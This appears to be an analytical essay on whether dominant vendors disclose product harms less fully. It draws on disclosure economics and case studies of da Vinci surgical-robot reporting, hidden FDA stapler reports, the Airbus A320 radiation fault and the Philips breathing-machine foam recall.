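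A cartel probably discloses more than competing sellers because it can raise its price after good news without a rival undercutting it, which makes more disclosure worth paying for. This seems to outweigh the cartel's reason to disclose less, which is that good news about one product hurts sales of the other. The result depends on disclosure being costly, because the unravelling argument would apply again if disclosure were free. *Voluntary Quality Disclosure and Market Interaction* also found that two competing companies reveal less than a monopolist, and that a company which discloses first reveals less than it would if both disclosed at once.

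*Competition and Disclosure* (Board, 2009) showed that competition can prevent full disclosure even when disclosure is free, so that perhaps only high-quality companies disclose. One reason is that disclosure can intensify price competition. In a model by Hotz and Xiao, better-informed customers can become more sensitive to price, so rivals cut prices and earn less. Either company may then prefer not to disclose. A monopolist has no rivals to compete with on price, so it lacks this reason to withhold information. Board also found that mandatory disclosure can help consumers at the companies' expense, contrary to Grossman's view that it serves no purpose when disclosure is free.

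Janssen and Roy (2011), in *Strategic Disclosure and Signaling of Product Quality with Price Competition*, also explained why companies rarely disclose voluntarily. In their explanation, companies can signal quality through their prices, so they have less need to disclose it directly.

These results depend on companies setting prices in response to one another's disclosures. *Horizontal Product Differentiation* found that full disclosure is generally the only stable outcome when companies can also disclose their rivals' features and announce their prices at the same time. The features in that model are matters of taste, so the finding does not apply directly to safety, but it suggests that a ban on publishing test results about a rival's product could remove much of the benefit of having a rival.

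In the model by Levin and colleagues, a cartel discloses more because it lowers its quality cutoff, but the worst products still fall below it. The extra disclosure does little for patients because it mostly covers products of middling quality, whereas incident reports matter most for the worst ones.

### Evidence from recalls

A recall is a kind of disclosure, because the company publicly admits that something is wrong with its product. Mukherjee, Ball and colleagues (2022), in *Hiding in the Herd*, studied when carmakers announce recalls. The trade magazine FenderBender gives the main figures in *Study: Automakers Hold Recalls To Reduce Negative Attention*. Of 3,117 recalls from 1966 to 2013, 73% came in clusters, which lasted 34 days and contained 7.6 recalls on average. The company that opened a cluster suffered a 67% larger share-price penalty than those that followed.

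A company with bad news therefore has a reason to wait until a rival has gone first. The clustering of recalls is weaker evidence than the headline figure suggests. The averages imply that clusters covered about 58% of the period, so recalls came roughly twice as often inside clusters as outside them. Recalls can also cluster by chance, or because several carmakers use the same part. The share-price penalty is better evidence of a motive to delay, though it does not prove that any particular company delayed.

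For comparison, the researchers used FDA recalls of drugs and medical devices from 2003 to 2012. Companies had to give the FDA the date they became aware of a defect, which the car safety regulator did not require. Kaitlin Wowak, one of the researchers, argued in the University of Notre Dame's *Automakers delay recalls to minimize stock penalties* that requiring this date from carmakers might discourage them from delaying recalls. Such a rule might help but would not be enough on its own, since device makers have to date their adverse-event reports and still file many of them late.

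A monopolist could recall sooner than a firm with competitors, because it has no rival's recall to wait for, or later, because no rival's recall would lessen the damage from its own. The car data cannot show which is more likely, because carmakers had competitors throughout the period.

Competition between drug makers gives a more direct test. *Product competition, managerial discretion, and manufacturing recalls in the U.S. pharmaceutical industry* (Ball, Shah and Wowak, 2018) examined 939 recalls by 64 companies from 2002 to 2014. Medical Xpress' *Price competition for generic drugs linked to increase in manufacturing-related recalls* (2018) reported that more competition from generic drugs was associated with more serious manufacturing problems. The researchers also suspected that competition made managers less willing to announce recalls when they had a choice. In the earlier formula,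 competition may have both raised the harm rate and lowered the reporting share.

This is indirect evidence against the idea that more competitors always means more openness, because nobody observed the recalls that managers decided against. Drugs with many generic versions may also differ from other drugs in age, price or ease of manufacture, any of which could affect recalls. Generic versions of a drug are close substitutes that compete mainly on price, while competing surgical robots or voting machines differ in many ways.

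### What to expect from a dominant vendor

A dominant vendor's openness should depend on whether the customer has already bought its product. A hospital choosing its first surgical robot can demand failure data and decline to buy if the vendor refuses. The vendor has a reason to answer and no price war to fear, so theory gives little reason to expect it to be less open than competing vendors. After the sale, a locked-in hospital has lost much of this bargaining power, and no rival stands to gain by exposing faults. Dominance should therefore do the most harm to disclosure about products already in use, including incident reports. By the same reasoning, a vendor that still has many first-time customers to win should be more open than one whose customers nearly all own its product already.

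These models mostly cover voluntary disclosure, so they explain little about what happens when the law requires it. A device maker deciding whether to file a required report, for example, has to consider its chances of getting caught if it doesn't. The models also leave out cases where only the company has access to information about the harm. Even in the model of secret settlements, injured customers know they have been hurt and can at least complain to the company.

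This work largely does not test the claim that a dominant vendor detects rare faults sooner, because most of the models assume that the seller already knows how good its product is. In Daughety and Reinganum's model, the company has to learn this from complaints, but it has no competitors, so the model cannot show whether several smaller companies would take longer to find out.

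## Unfiled, late and hidden reports: surgical robots and staplers

A manufacturer can keep a failure out of the public record by never reporting it, reporting it late, or filing the report with the FDA where the public cannot see it. An unfiled report lowers the reporting share permanently, while a late one lowers it only until it is filed. When reports are hidden, the FDA may know how often a product fails even though surgeons and patients do not. A company needs the FDA's agreement to file hidden reports. It can file late or not at all on its own, though doing so is illegal if the event was reportable.

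Some reports on the da Vinci surgical robot were never filed, some were filed late, and others were hidden, at a time when no other company sold a comparable robot. Hidden reports were also routine for surgical staplers, which have two main makers, so comparing the two products gives some idea of how much market share affects reporting.

### Injuries found in court records

The FDA cleared the da Vinci in 2000, after a trial with 233 patients at a Mexico City hospital. Over the next twelve years American surgeons used it in more than a million operations. Cooper, Ibrahim, Lyu and Makary (2013), a team at Johns Hopkins University, checked how many of the resulting injuries were reported to the FDA. They found that from January 2000 to August 2012 the agency received 245 reports of patients harmed in da Vinci surgery, including 71 deaths (HospiMedica, *Robotic Surgery Complications Extensively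 Underreported*, 2013), or about one reported harm for every 4,000 operations. The FDA's MAUDE database also held thousands of reports of mishaps that hurt nobody.

To find injuries missing from MAUDE, the FDA's database, the Johns Hopkins team searched LexisNexis, an archive of news stories and legal documents, and PACER, the electronic records of the US federal courts, and then looked for each case in MAUDE. They found eight cases with faulty reporting. Five still had no report an average of 4.1 years after the event, and the other three were reported almost two years after the event on average. Lowes (2013), in *Complications of Robotic Surgery Underreported*, gives two of the delays as 930 and 292 days. Press coverage seems to have prompted at least one late report. KFF Health News' *As Robot-Assisted Surgery Expands, Are Patients And Providers Getting Enough Information?* describes a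 patient who was injured and died in 2009, and whose report reached the FDA two weeks after the Wall Street Journal wrote about him.

Makary told Clark (2013), in *Injuries Linked to Da Vinci Surgeries Underreported, Researchers Say*, that if 60% of such severe cases had gone unreported, then probably many milder ones had too. The 60% is five of these eight cases, but the team had picked the eight because their reports were missing, late or faulty. The right denominator is every case the team found in the legal databases. Investors who later sued Intuitive put that number at 70 in their *Second Amended Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Federal Securities Laws* (2017). They wanted Intuitive's reporting to look bad, so they had no reason to inflate the number. On that count, 7% of the cases had no report and another 4% had a late or faulty one.

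The 7% is probably too low for da Vinci injuries in general, because the manufacturer has certainly heard about any injury that leads to a lawsuit against it, and most injured patients never sue. Makary also mentioned a lawyer in Louisiana who had about 20 injured clients, which would be 8% of all the harm reported nationwide in twelve years. This is an anecdote, and some of those injuries may have been unrelated to the robot, but it suggests that the record is incomplete.

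Intuitive replied that it "can only report adverse events after it becomes aware of them", and this fits some of the cases. In March 2009 a woman in Tacoma, Washington, had a robotic operation for endometriosis that took nearly 11 hours. Ten days later, emergency doctors found that her colon and rectum had been torn. Nobody filed a report that year. According to the National Center for Health Research's *New Concerns on Robotic Surgeries*, which reprints a New York Times article, Intuitive learned of the injury only when she sued. If so, nobody had told the company about the injury before then, and having a rival robot maker in the market would have made no difference.

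The reply does not fit every case. The investors alleged that in one unreported death, an Intuitive representative saw the patient die in the operating room. If so, the company would have known at once, because the law treats what any employee knows as known to the company.

Intuitive also asked for a comparable study of open and keyhole surgery. The request is fair because Cooper and colleagues had no comparison group. If 7% of lawsuits over ordinary keyhole instruments also had no matching report, the da Vinci's missing reports would reflect a general problem with device reporting.

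### Warning the hospitals but not the FDA

One of the da Vinci's instruments is a pair of scissors that uses an electric current to cut tissue and stop bleeding. A disposable sleeve, the tip cover, insulates everything except the blades. If the cover tore, the current could jump through the hole and burn an organ the surgeon was not touching. FDA inspectors later counted 134 complaints to Intuitive about tip covers, 82 of which had led to device reports. Leaving the other 52 unreported was not necessarily a violation, since a torn cover found before an operation, for example, may not be a reportable event.

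Intuitive noticed the pattern and wrote to hospitals on 10 October 2011 with advice on using the covers and on safe power settings. A company that takes such a step to reduce a health risk must tell the FDA within ten working days. Intuitive told the FDA on 19 April 2013, eighteen months after the letter, when inspectors were already on site. The FDA posted *Class 2 Device Recall EndoWrist MCS Tip Cover Accessory* (2013) on 29 May. It lists 50,000 boxes of ten covers and gives "Device Design" as the cause, whereas Intuitive said the recall was meant to clarify the labelling.

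The FDA had missed an earlier chance to find this out. Intuitive Surgical said in its annual report for 2013 that the agency had inspected the same site in January 2012, three months after the letters went out, and had not issued a list of objections.

The 2013 inspection led to the FDA's *Warning Letter* (2013), dated 16 July, which listed four sets of letters to hospitals that Intuitive had failed to report. One set concerned the tip covers. The others concerned thyroid operations, for which the FDA had not cleared the robot; the inspection of the tubes that guide the instruments; and a warning against throat surgery on children. The FDA also objected to how Intuitive had handled the tip covers. Surgeons commonly cleaned the scissors inside the patient, which could tear the covers, and Intuitive knew that patients had been injured this way. It had put a warning in the instructions but could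 not show inspectors that it had considered the problem in the design.

The FDA had already told Intuitive about unreported corrections in 2002 and again in 2008. It closed the 2013 case on 25 April 2014, after deciding that the company had dealt with the violations.

The violations in the warning letter concern corrections. Some news coverage treated the letter as a finding that Intuitive had hidden injuries, but the company had filed 82 reports on the tip covers. A researcher could have found those reports in MAUDE in 2012, but could not have learned that Intuitive had seen a pattern in them and was warning its customers. Another episode in the same inspection looks worse. According to the inspection findings quoted in the investors' complaint, Intuitive told the FDA in April 2013 that no device reports were connected with its withdrawal of thyroid surgery, but the inspector found five.

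The tip cover case partly supports the claim that dominance helps a company detect faults. Intuitive received complaints from many hospitals, connected the complaints and warned all its affected customers, which no single hospital could have done. But it left surgeons to fix the problem, and for eighteen months neither the FDA nor the patients knew about the warning.

### Why reports more than doubled in 2013

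The FDA received 1,595 reports on robotic surgery in 2012 and 3,697 in 2013 up to 3 November, according to a Bloomberg investigation reprinted in Claims Journal (2013). At that pace the 2013 total would have been about 4,400, or 2.8 times the 2012 figure. Surgeons did about 18% more robotic operations worldwide in the first nine months of 2013 than in the same months of 2012. After adjusting for that growth, reports still rose by a factor of about 2.3, which would have to come from changes in the harm rate or in the share of incidents reported.

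Intuitive Surgical (2013) had explained an earlier part of the rise that March. In September 2012 it had begun to file more reports of malfunctions, most often broken instrument cables, which make the instrument unusable until somebody replaces it. The company said that none of these malfunctions had injured anyone and that the robot's performance had not changed. Intuitive also moved some injuries from "other" to "serious injury". Analysts calculated that this nearly doubled the count of serious injuries for 2012, to 131.

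This explanation is probably right about the robot, since *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery*, a study of 14 years of FDA data, found that reported injuries and deaths per operation had stayed fairly constant. But if the robot had not got worse, then before September 2012 Intuitive had been leaving out a large class of malfunctions and labelling some serious injuries as less severe. Intuitive was not responding to a competitor when it changed its reporting, whether it found the problem itself and notified the FDA, as it said, or a meeting with the FDA left it no choice, as the investors alleged.

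The investors' estimate that Intuitive suppressed nearly half of all da Vinci reports is much too high. They based it on a count of 5,333 reports for 2000 to 2012 and another 3,117 in the first nine months of 2013. But many of the 2013 reports must have concerned events from that year, when surgeons were doing more operations and newspapers were writing about the robot. William Maisel, the chief scientist of the FDA's device unit, also named media attention as a possible cause of the rise.

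Reports of death and injury also rose, and many were filed late. They averaged about 10 a month in the year to August 2012 and 35 a month over the following thirteen months. In August 2013 there were more than 100, because Intuitive filed over 70 at once and labelled them as part of a "legal mediation effort". Most such filings that summer concerned events from six months to three or more years earlier.

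Intuitive's spokeswoman, Angela Wonson, said that in most of these cases nobody complained at the time of the operation, but years later a patient called a lawyer, who contacted the company, which then had to file. This is plausible, and it means a report can reach the public three years after an injury and still be legally on time. Everhart and colleagues measured delay from when the company learned of an event, whereas the Johns Hopkins team measured it from the event itself.

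But Intuitive was learning of injuries much faster than it was reporting them. From late 2012 it signed confidential agreements with injured patients that paused the time limit for suing while the two sides negotiated. The investors, citing a court order in a related insurance case, said these agreements covered 193 claims at the end of 2012 and 2,248 by 27 June 2013. That is more than 300 new claims a month, about ten times the rate at which the FDA was receiving death and injury reports. Some claims may have been too vague to be reportable. Wonson also said that the FDA allowed extra time to investigate some of them, so the agency may have permitted at least part of the delay.

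The FDA could not tell what the rise meant. In 2013 it surveyed 11 surgeons who had each done between 70 and 600 robotic operations. They reported fewer complications and shorter recoveries, but also robot arms that collided or missed their target. The survey was far too small to show whether the rate of harm had changed.

### One report for 1,400 injuries

Most of the legal claims did not become individual public reports. KFF Health News' *Hidden FDA Reports Detail Harm Caused By Scores Of Medical Devices* found that, within months of the Johns Hopkins study, the FDA let Intuitive file a single report for about 1,400 injuries alleged in lawsuits, some dating back to 2004. The details went to the FDA in a spreadsheet. Intuitive later filed smaller batches of 99 and 130 injuries the same way.

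Someone counting MAUDE entries would have counted the first filing as one injury, although it listed 1,400, eight times the 174 that the Johns Hopkins team had found for 2000 to 2012. These are allegations, and some may repeat earlier reports or have nothing to do with the robot. But ordinary MAUDE reports are also unverified, and the FDA publishes them individually so that outsiders can judge them. Anyone who noticed the filing could request the spreadsheet under the Freedom of Information Act, but getting it could take up to two years. Homa Alemzadeh, an engineer who was using MAUDE data to build software that detects errors in robotic surgery, had not known that the exemption existed.

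The FDA gave the same exemption to competing makers of pelvic mesh, a fabric that surgeons implant to hold up pelvic organs, so it had not designed the arrangement for a monopolist. In 2017, eight of these manufacturers used the exemption to submit nearly 12,000 injury reports. Like Intuitive, the mesh makers faced a very large number of lawsuits.

The publicity did cost Intuitive money. It recorded charges of $82.4 million in 2014 for settling patients' claims, and Mealey's (2018) reported that the company and some of its executives would pay investors $42.5 million over allegedly misleading statements about safety and compliance. In August 2021 FDA inspectors still found that it had failed to identify events it should have reported, according to Global Key Solutions' *FDA 483*, a summary of their findings. The inspectors linked these failures to problems that included deaths and injuries,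 and one of the instruments involved was Intuitive's own robotic stapler. The FDA classed the case as one for voluntary correction. Global Key Solutions also records that an inspection ending on 5 November 2025 again found unreported corrections and device reports filed after the 30-day limit.

The public record is now much fuller, but it is still awkward for outsiders to use. In February 2026 a *Citizen Petition* (2026) asked the FDA to seek a recall of the newest model, the da Vinci 5, because it could lose power during surgery. The petitioners found 928 possibly relevant da Vinci reports received since the start of 2025, but only 50 carried the da Vinci 5's clearance number. They read those 50 and concluded that between 17 and 35 described the fault. They warned that other reports had a wrong clearance number or none, so nobody outside Intuitive could easily tell how many reports of the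 fault the petitioners had missed.

### Staplers and the hidden database

A surgical stapler cuts tissue and seals the edges with rows of staples in one movement. If it cuts a large blood vessel and fails to seal it, the patient can bleed to death within minutes. Dr Douglas Kwazneski was assisting at an appendix operation in Pittsburgh when the stapler locked up. He searched the FDA's public database for similar cases and found nothing. He then surveyed leading surgeons, and more than two-thirds had experienced a stapler malfunction or knew a colleague who had.

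Many of the reports were in a database that only the FDA could read. By the late 1990s, after scandals over underreporting, device companies faced criminal penalties, and the FDA was receiving thousands of reports a month with about 15 people to review them. Larry Kessler, an FDA official at the time, described reading one nearly identical report after another as "mind-numbing". So in 2000 the FDA began to exempt some manufacturers from filing individual public reports of well-known problems. Those companies instead sent a spreadsheet every three, six or twelve months, which let reviewers look for new problems or sudden increases. They still had to report deaths individually and in public.

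At first the programme covered only a few devices, and the FDA published the list. It later covered about 100 devices, and the list was no longer public. When KFF Health News asked about the programme, few people outside the FDA seemed to know of it. Robert Califf, the agency's commissioner from 2016 to 2017, had never heard of it, and neither had the device experts at ECRI, a nonprofit that advises hospitals on equipment safety.

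KFF Health News' *More Than Half Of Surgical Stapler Malfunctions Went To Hidden FDA Database* gives the FDA's combined count of reports on surgical staplers and staples from 2011 to 2018. Of nearly 110,000 reports, more than 56,000 went to a database the public could not see. In 2016 the public database received 84 reports of stapler injuries or malfunctions, and the hidden one received nearly 10,000. Those figures overstate the gap because companies also filed stapler problems publicly under the heading "staples".

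Even that may be too generous for the years when the exemption was in force. Medtronic, which KFF Health News says has been described as the market leader, used reporting exemptions for staplers until July 2017. Its public reports on staples rose from 1,000 in 2015 to 11,000 in 2018. If its staples failed equally often in both years, only about 9% of the 2015 problems were public at the time. Some of the 2018 reports may have been a backlog. Publicity about the hidden reports cannot explain the jump, because the press did not reveal them until March 2019.

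The FDA defended the exemptions, saying that they covered issues that were "well-known and well-documented with the FDA" and made its reviews more efficient. The scheme was a reasonable way to save reviewers' time, and it kept the FDA better informed than if companies had filed nothing. But the surgeons who had to choose a stapler and prepare for it to fail did not have the FDA's information.

It is also unclear whether the FDA made much use of its private data. It left staplers in the lowest risk class, with tongue depressors, throughout the exemption. It withdrew the staplers' exemption in February 2019, after KFF Health News had been requesting records on such exemptions for months. The agency had held most of the relevant reports for years, but it began a review of stapler safety only after the first KFF story ran in March. It also ended the programme after that story, and in June it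 released 5.7 million hidden reports on 108 devices. ECRI then named the misuse of surgical staplers as the top hazard on its yearly list, and by October 2021 the FDA had put staplers under stricter oversight.

Something similar had happened with filters that doctors place in a vein to catch blood clots. The cardiologist Rita Redberg asked an FDA official why the agency had not warned doctors sooner that the filters could break. The official told her that the FDA had not known how many reports it had until it heard about a forthcoming study and looked more closely at its database.

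Makers of more than 5,000 types of device can still report malfunctions to the FDA in quarterly batches, but must file a public report giving the number of events in each batch, according to KFF Health News' *Medical Device Failures Brought To Light Now Bolster Lawsuits And Research*. This is an improvement, but it depends on companies entering the number correctly, and Kenner's figures show that they often failed to do so. In 2019 the FDA was also still accepting summaries of hundreds of deaths at a time for some devices that medical societies track in their own registries.

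### Dominance among the explanations

The released data and the FDA's own figures do not fit the idea that vendor dominance is the main reason for hidden reports. If it were, those reports should be concentrated in markets with one leading vendor.

| Product | Sellers | Hidden reports |
|---|---|---|
| da Vinci robot | One | About 1,400 in the first batch |
| Surgical staplers and staples | Two main makers | More than 56,000 (2011–2018) |
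| Pelvic mesh | At least eight | Nearly 12,000 (2017 alone) |
| Breast implants | Several | Nearly 500,000 |
| Dental implants | Several | More than 2 million |

The volume of similar reports explains the use of summary reporting for staplers better than market share does. Kessler said the number of stapler malfunctions made staplers an obvious choice for the programme, and Covidien, the stapler maker that Medtronic now owns, said in court records that the FDA had invited it to send summaries in 2001. Market share may still matter indirectly. A company that sells more staplers produces more stapler reports, so the FDA saves more work by letting it send a spreadsheet, and a dominant vendor could end up with the least visible record as a result.

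Competition did not prevent this either. Ethicon, the other large stapler maker and part of Johnson & Johnson, said it had not used the exemption, so it had a reason to want Medtronic's figures made public, but journalists were the ones who revealed them. The exemption could even give a company an advantage over its rivals. Christine Posin, a consultant to device makers, pointed out that a sales representative could show surgeons the public reports on two products when most of the reports on one of them were hidden. In 2016 a surgeon comparing Medtronic's staplers with Ethicon's in MAUDE might well have concluded that Medtronic's were safer, whether or not they were.

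Dominance is a more plausible explanation for the late and unfiled da Vinci reports, since Intuitive had no rival to publicise them, but the evidence is still thin. In the second quarter of 2013, after months of bad publicity, Intuitive's revenue from selling robots fell 6% from a year earlier, to $216 million, while the number of operations rose 18%. Intuitive blamed hospital budgets, and Morgan Stanley's analysts thought safety concerns were part of the reason. If the analysts were right, hospitals without a robot could hold back, while those that had one kept using it. That pattern would fit customers being locked in after the sale. But operations had grown faster than 18% in the previous two years, so some surgeons or patients may have hesitated too.

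Weak enforcement is a simpler explanation than market dominance for the da Vinci's unreported corrections. The FDA objected in 2002, 2008 and 2013, and inspectors found unreported corrections again in 2025. Makary said the reporting requirement had "no teeth" and compared it to letting students grade their own exams. The late filers in Everhart and colleagues' data suggest that a company with several competitors might have ignored the FDA just as easily.

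Some injuries went unfiled because hospitals did not report them, particularly injuries that Intuitive learned of from lawsuits. This failure to report was common well beyond robotic surgery. Government inspectors found that 823 hospitals had sent the FDA at least one device report in 2003, but only 519 had in 2007. Underreporting by hospitals cannot explain the tip cover case, because hospitals had complained and Intuitive had understood the complaints well enough to write back.

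Intuitive had no comparable competitor when its reporting went wrong, so its history does not show how a rival would have affected it. Lawyers, reporters and academics provided some of the scrutiny a rival might have. Lawyers' injury claims forced Intuitive to report cases that hospitals had never passed on, but only because patients knew they had been hurt and suspected the robot. A patient whose surgeon replaced a broken instrument without telling them had no reason to call a lawyer, so the public depended on Intuitive to report malfunctions of that kind.

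## When one company holds the whole record

Concentration of data means that one company holds both the incident records and the denominator, the number of uses needed to calculate an incident rate. It differs from suppression, in which a company files reports late or not at all. Even if Intuitive had filed every da Vinci report on time, outsiders would still have learned about the robot almost entirely from Intuitive.

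In the earlier formula, R = N × h × s, suppression lowers the reporting share, s. Concentration makes it hard for anyone outside the company to determine s, because doing so requires an independent count of harms. An honest vendor therefore has trouble proving its honesty, and outsiders are unlikely to catch a dishonest one.

### Fourteen years of da Vinci reports

Homa Alemzadeh, the engineer who had not known about the FDA's reporting exemption, and four colleagues learned about as much from such a record as outsiders can. They wrote software to search 2.9 million MAUDE records from 2000 to 2013 for reports on surgical robots. It extracted the type of operation, what had broken and what the surgical team did next from each report's free text, and the researchers checked its output by hand. Their 2016 paper, *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery*, covered 10,624 events.

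| Type of event | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 144 | 1.4% |
| Injury | 1,391 | 13.1% |
| Malfunction | 8,061 | 75.9% |
| Other or not stated | 1,028 | 9.7% |

American surgeons did about 1.75 million robotic operations in those years, and roughly 0.6% of them led to a report. From 2007 on, deaths and injuries together averaged 83.4 per 100,000 operations.

Manufacturers and distributors filed about 98% of the reports. The operation counts also came from Intuitive. The researchers used its annual reports for 2010 to 2013 and measured graphs in its investor presentations for 2004 to 2009. Intuitive gave yearly figures by specialty only for gynaecology, urology and general surgery, so the researchers assumed that most of the remaining operations were on the heart, chest, head or neck. Deaths in this remainder came to 52.2 per 100,000 operations, against 5.7 in the other specialties.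 This ninefold difference would matter to anyone considering robotic heart surgery, but the estimate depends on subtracting the specialty figures from the company's totals.

The researchers call their rates lower bounds because both likely errors push them down. MAUDE misses events, which makes the numerator too small, and a company may overstate the number of operations to investors, which makes the denominator too large. When two sources disagreed about a year's operations, the researchers chose the larger number.

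Studies by individual hospitals provided a partial outside check. They found malfunctions in 3% of robotic operations on average, about six times the 0.46% in the MAUDE data. If both counted the same things, about 15% of malfunctions were reported. The true share was probably higher, because hospitals may have counted small faults that nobody had to report. The hospital rates also varied widely, from 0.4% to 8%.

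Reports may undercount events during robotic surgery and still overstate the harm the robot caused. The researchers read the 86 death reports received before 2013, and in half of them the reporter blamed the ordinary risks of surgery. Nearly a third gave no usable cause. The injury reports are stronger evidence of harm from the robot, since 62% of the 410 they read involved a malfunction.

The researchers' assumption that few deaths and injuries went unreported looks wrong. They based it on the FDA's requiring such reports and monitoring companies, but the agency received 996 of the 1,535 reports in 2013, the year of the inspection and the bad publicity. The same study done a year earlier would have found about a third as many. The 1,400 alleged injuries that Intuitive filed as a single report would nearly double the total if all were genuine and not already counted.

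Nobody seems to have replaced these figures with better ones. Keenan, Kavanagh and colleagues (2026), in *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery*, searched the literature up to May 2026 and still relied on the 2000–2013 data as the most comprehensive. They found no source that measured the rate per hour of robot use, so they estimated it by assuming that a routine operation takes 2.5 hours at the console. Their table gives about 8.3 injuries and deaths per 1,000 hours, but 83.4 per 100,000 operations, at 2.5 hours each, works out at about 0.3 per 1,000 hours. Intuitive could presumably calculate the rate from its own records.

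### One flight and 6,000 aircraft

Still, there is a good case for letting one company hold the data. Its records use the same categories throughout, and its engineers know which parts and software each unit contains. It sees rare faults across the whole fleet, and once it understands one it can fix every unit. The Airbus A320 is the best recent example.

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 was flying from Cancún to Newark at 35,000 feet in smooth air when its nose dropped without a command from the pilots. Adam Report's *Airbus A320-232, N605JB, incident occurred on October 30, 2025* (2026), which reprints the preliminary findings of the US accident investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), puts the loss of height at about 100 feet. Eighteen passengers and four flight attendants suffered minor injuries, and the crew diverted to Tampa.

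JetBlue's engineers read the flight data and blamed one of the elevator aileron computers, which move the surfaces that pitch and roll the aircraft. According to the report the airline then sent to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, quoted in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025* (2026), mechanics replaced the computer, tested the system and cleared it for service. A single airline could easily have concluded that only this unit was faulty.

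The affected computers went to their maker, Thales, whose staff examined them with NTSB investigators present. Airbus meanwhile reviewed the control system's design and found a possible weakness in the software. On 28 November Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation might corrupt data that the flight controls need. *Single Event Upset*, an explanation from the Belgian solar research centre SIDC, describes the most likely trigger as a high-energy particle that flipped one bit in the computer's memory.

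European and American regulators issued emergency orders the same day, and airlines had to fix each affected aircraft before it next carried passengers. According to EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which replaced the European order, the fault could in the worst case have moved the elevators enough to overload the aircraft's structure. On 1 December, 32 days after the JetBlue flight, Airbus (2025) reported that fewer than 100 of about 6,000 potentially affected aircraft still needed work.

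Airbus could tell which aircraft had the faulty software version and which version would be safe to put back, which no airline could have done alone. But having a single designer also helped spread the fault. EASA (2026), the European regulator, traces the weakness to a software update, which reached thousands of aircraft through the same channel that later delivered the repair.

The A320 case is also weaker evidence for concentrating incident data than it first appears. One flight with a working data recorder was enough for Airbus to find the fault, without adding up rare events from across its fleet. The passengers and crew felt the drop, JetBlue had the flight data, and the NTSB knew about the incident the same day, though only Airbus and Thales had detailed knowledge of the design. The case supports having one party able to repair everything, which is compatible with many parties holding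 the incident records.

A lawsuit by passengers makes the history look less impressive. *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent*, from AirlineGeeks, reports their allegation that JetBlue already knew of a recurring autopilot glitch across its fleet, which occurred when control switched from one of these computers to another. The complaint makes this claim "upon information and belief", meaning the plaintiffs cannot yet prove it. They also note that French investigators mentioned a switchover and not radiation. But the French notice, BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, only passes on preliminary information from the United States, and corrupted data in one computer might itself have caused the switch. If the passengers are right about the earlier glitches, the fast response began only after people were hurt.

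### Eleven years of complaints at Philips

In 2021 Philips recalled its breathing machines because of the polyester-based polyurethane foam inside them. Its American subsidiary, Philips Respironics, had used the foam since 2008 to quieten ventilators and the bedside machines that keep the airways of people with sleep apnoea open at night. Heat and moisture can break the foam down, and the machine then blows the particles and gases towards the user's lungs.

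ProPublica found that in June 2010 the company discovered foam particles in a machine that a customer had returned. By the end of 2014 it had received more than 500 complaints of contamination, and by the 2021 recall it had withheld more than 3,700 from the FDA. A second ProPublica article reported that the agency did receive hundreds of reports about dirt in the machines, but only 30 of them, between 2011 and April 2021, specifically described crumbling foam. The FDA said the general contamination could have come from outside the machines.

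Philips also had laboratory results. FDA (2021) inspectors found that the company knew in November 2015 that another Philips business was servicing ventilators because of degrading foam. They counted at least 14 tests, assessments or other occasions between April 2016 and January 2021 on which the company learned of problems with the foam or the chemicals it gave off but did not analyze the risk adequately and promptly. A December 2020 assessment described the degraded foam as a "significant biological risk" to patients. The inspectors' list is not a final FDA decision, but much of it quotes the company's own documents.

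The widely repeated figure of over 220,000 deserves less trust. It is the number of results from an FDA search of Philips's complaints since 2008, cited in a letter from Senator Blumenthal's office (2022). The search terms included "airway" and "black", which could match many unrelated complaints. Citeline's *‘A Very Broad Search’* (2021) reported Philips's objection that it was "a very broad search". The 3,700 figure is more reliable because Philips itself labelled most of those complaints as foam degradation when it finally filed them.

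Philips responds that it received few complaints about the foam before the recall, evaluated them case by case, and acted soon after it understood their potential significance in early 2021. It says it had judged that the complaints did not need reporting and later filed them "out of an abundance of caution". Philips (2026) still says that it identified the possible risks in 2021, from user reports and initial testing. It also says that later tests show its sleep apnoea machines are unlikely to cause appreciable harm.

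Those later tests matter for how many people the foam hurt, which remains in dispute, but they do not explain why Philips kept quiet about 2016 tests that showed the foam breaking down. The company's defence that staff evaluated complaints case by case is also odd, because it had all of them. A few black specks in one machine might be household dust, but 500 similar complaints are a pattern that only Philips could see.

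Outsiders also could not easily see the delay afterwards. When a company updates a report, the FDA tells it to replace the date it first learned of the problem, and the public database shows only the new date. In a sample of more than 100,000 updated and late complaints from two dozen large manufacturers, ProPublica found changed dates on one in five.

Reports rose sharply after Philips disclosed the problem. MassDevice counts 105,000 since April 2021, including 385 that mentioned a death. Philips is right that these reports do not prove its machines caused the illnesses, and many users reported only because they had heard of the recall. The jump reflects a change in the share of problems reported more than a change in the rate of harm, since for ten years people who found black dust in their masks had little reason to think anyone else had it too.

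Philips was a leading seller but not a monopolist. iData Research's *Philips Recall* suggests that Philips was ahead of its main rival, ResMed, when the recall began. By 2024 ResMed had 62% of the market, according to the investment bank Jefferies, helped by Philips's departure. ProPublica notes that Philips's top competitor had chosen a different foam, so that company would have gained much by showing that Philips's foam crumbled. A rival could have bought used Philips machines and opened them up, but it could not have read customers' complaints, which went to Philips along with their broken machines.

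So the Philips case counts against concentrated data more than against dominance.

### A month against eleven years

Philips was legally required to report, so a reporting duty does not explain the difference between the two cases. The difference is that somebody besides the manufacturer also reported the A320 fault. JetBlue filed its own report with the regulator, and accident investigators took the flight recorders. A hospital would have had some duty to report a dangerous ventilator, but most sleep apnoea machines are used at home by patients, who have no duty to report problems.

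The A320 fault was also far easier to notice. It hurt 22 people within seconds, in front of a trained crew, and left a recording. The foam was inside a closed case. ProPublica interviewed one user who washed black particles out of the tube with soap and water, and another who kept finding them on his pillow. Cancers and lung infections have many other causes, and a patient who fell ill after years of use would not naturally suspect the machine.

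The fixes also differed in cost. Most aircraft only needed a recent software update undone, which ch-aviation says took a few hours at most, though some older aircraft needed new hardware. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) estimates three hours' labour, or $255, for each of about 550 American aircraft, a total of $140,250. The estimate excludes disruption to flights and the cost of parts, for which the FAA had no figures. Philips projected $606 million for 5.5 million machines, or about $110 each, according to Medical Device Network. It also stopped taking orders for new sleep therapy systems, and annual revenue in the division that includes them fell by a fifth between 2020 and 2022.

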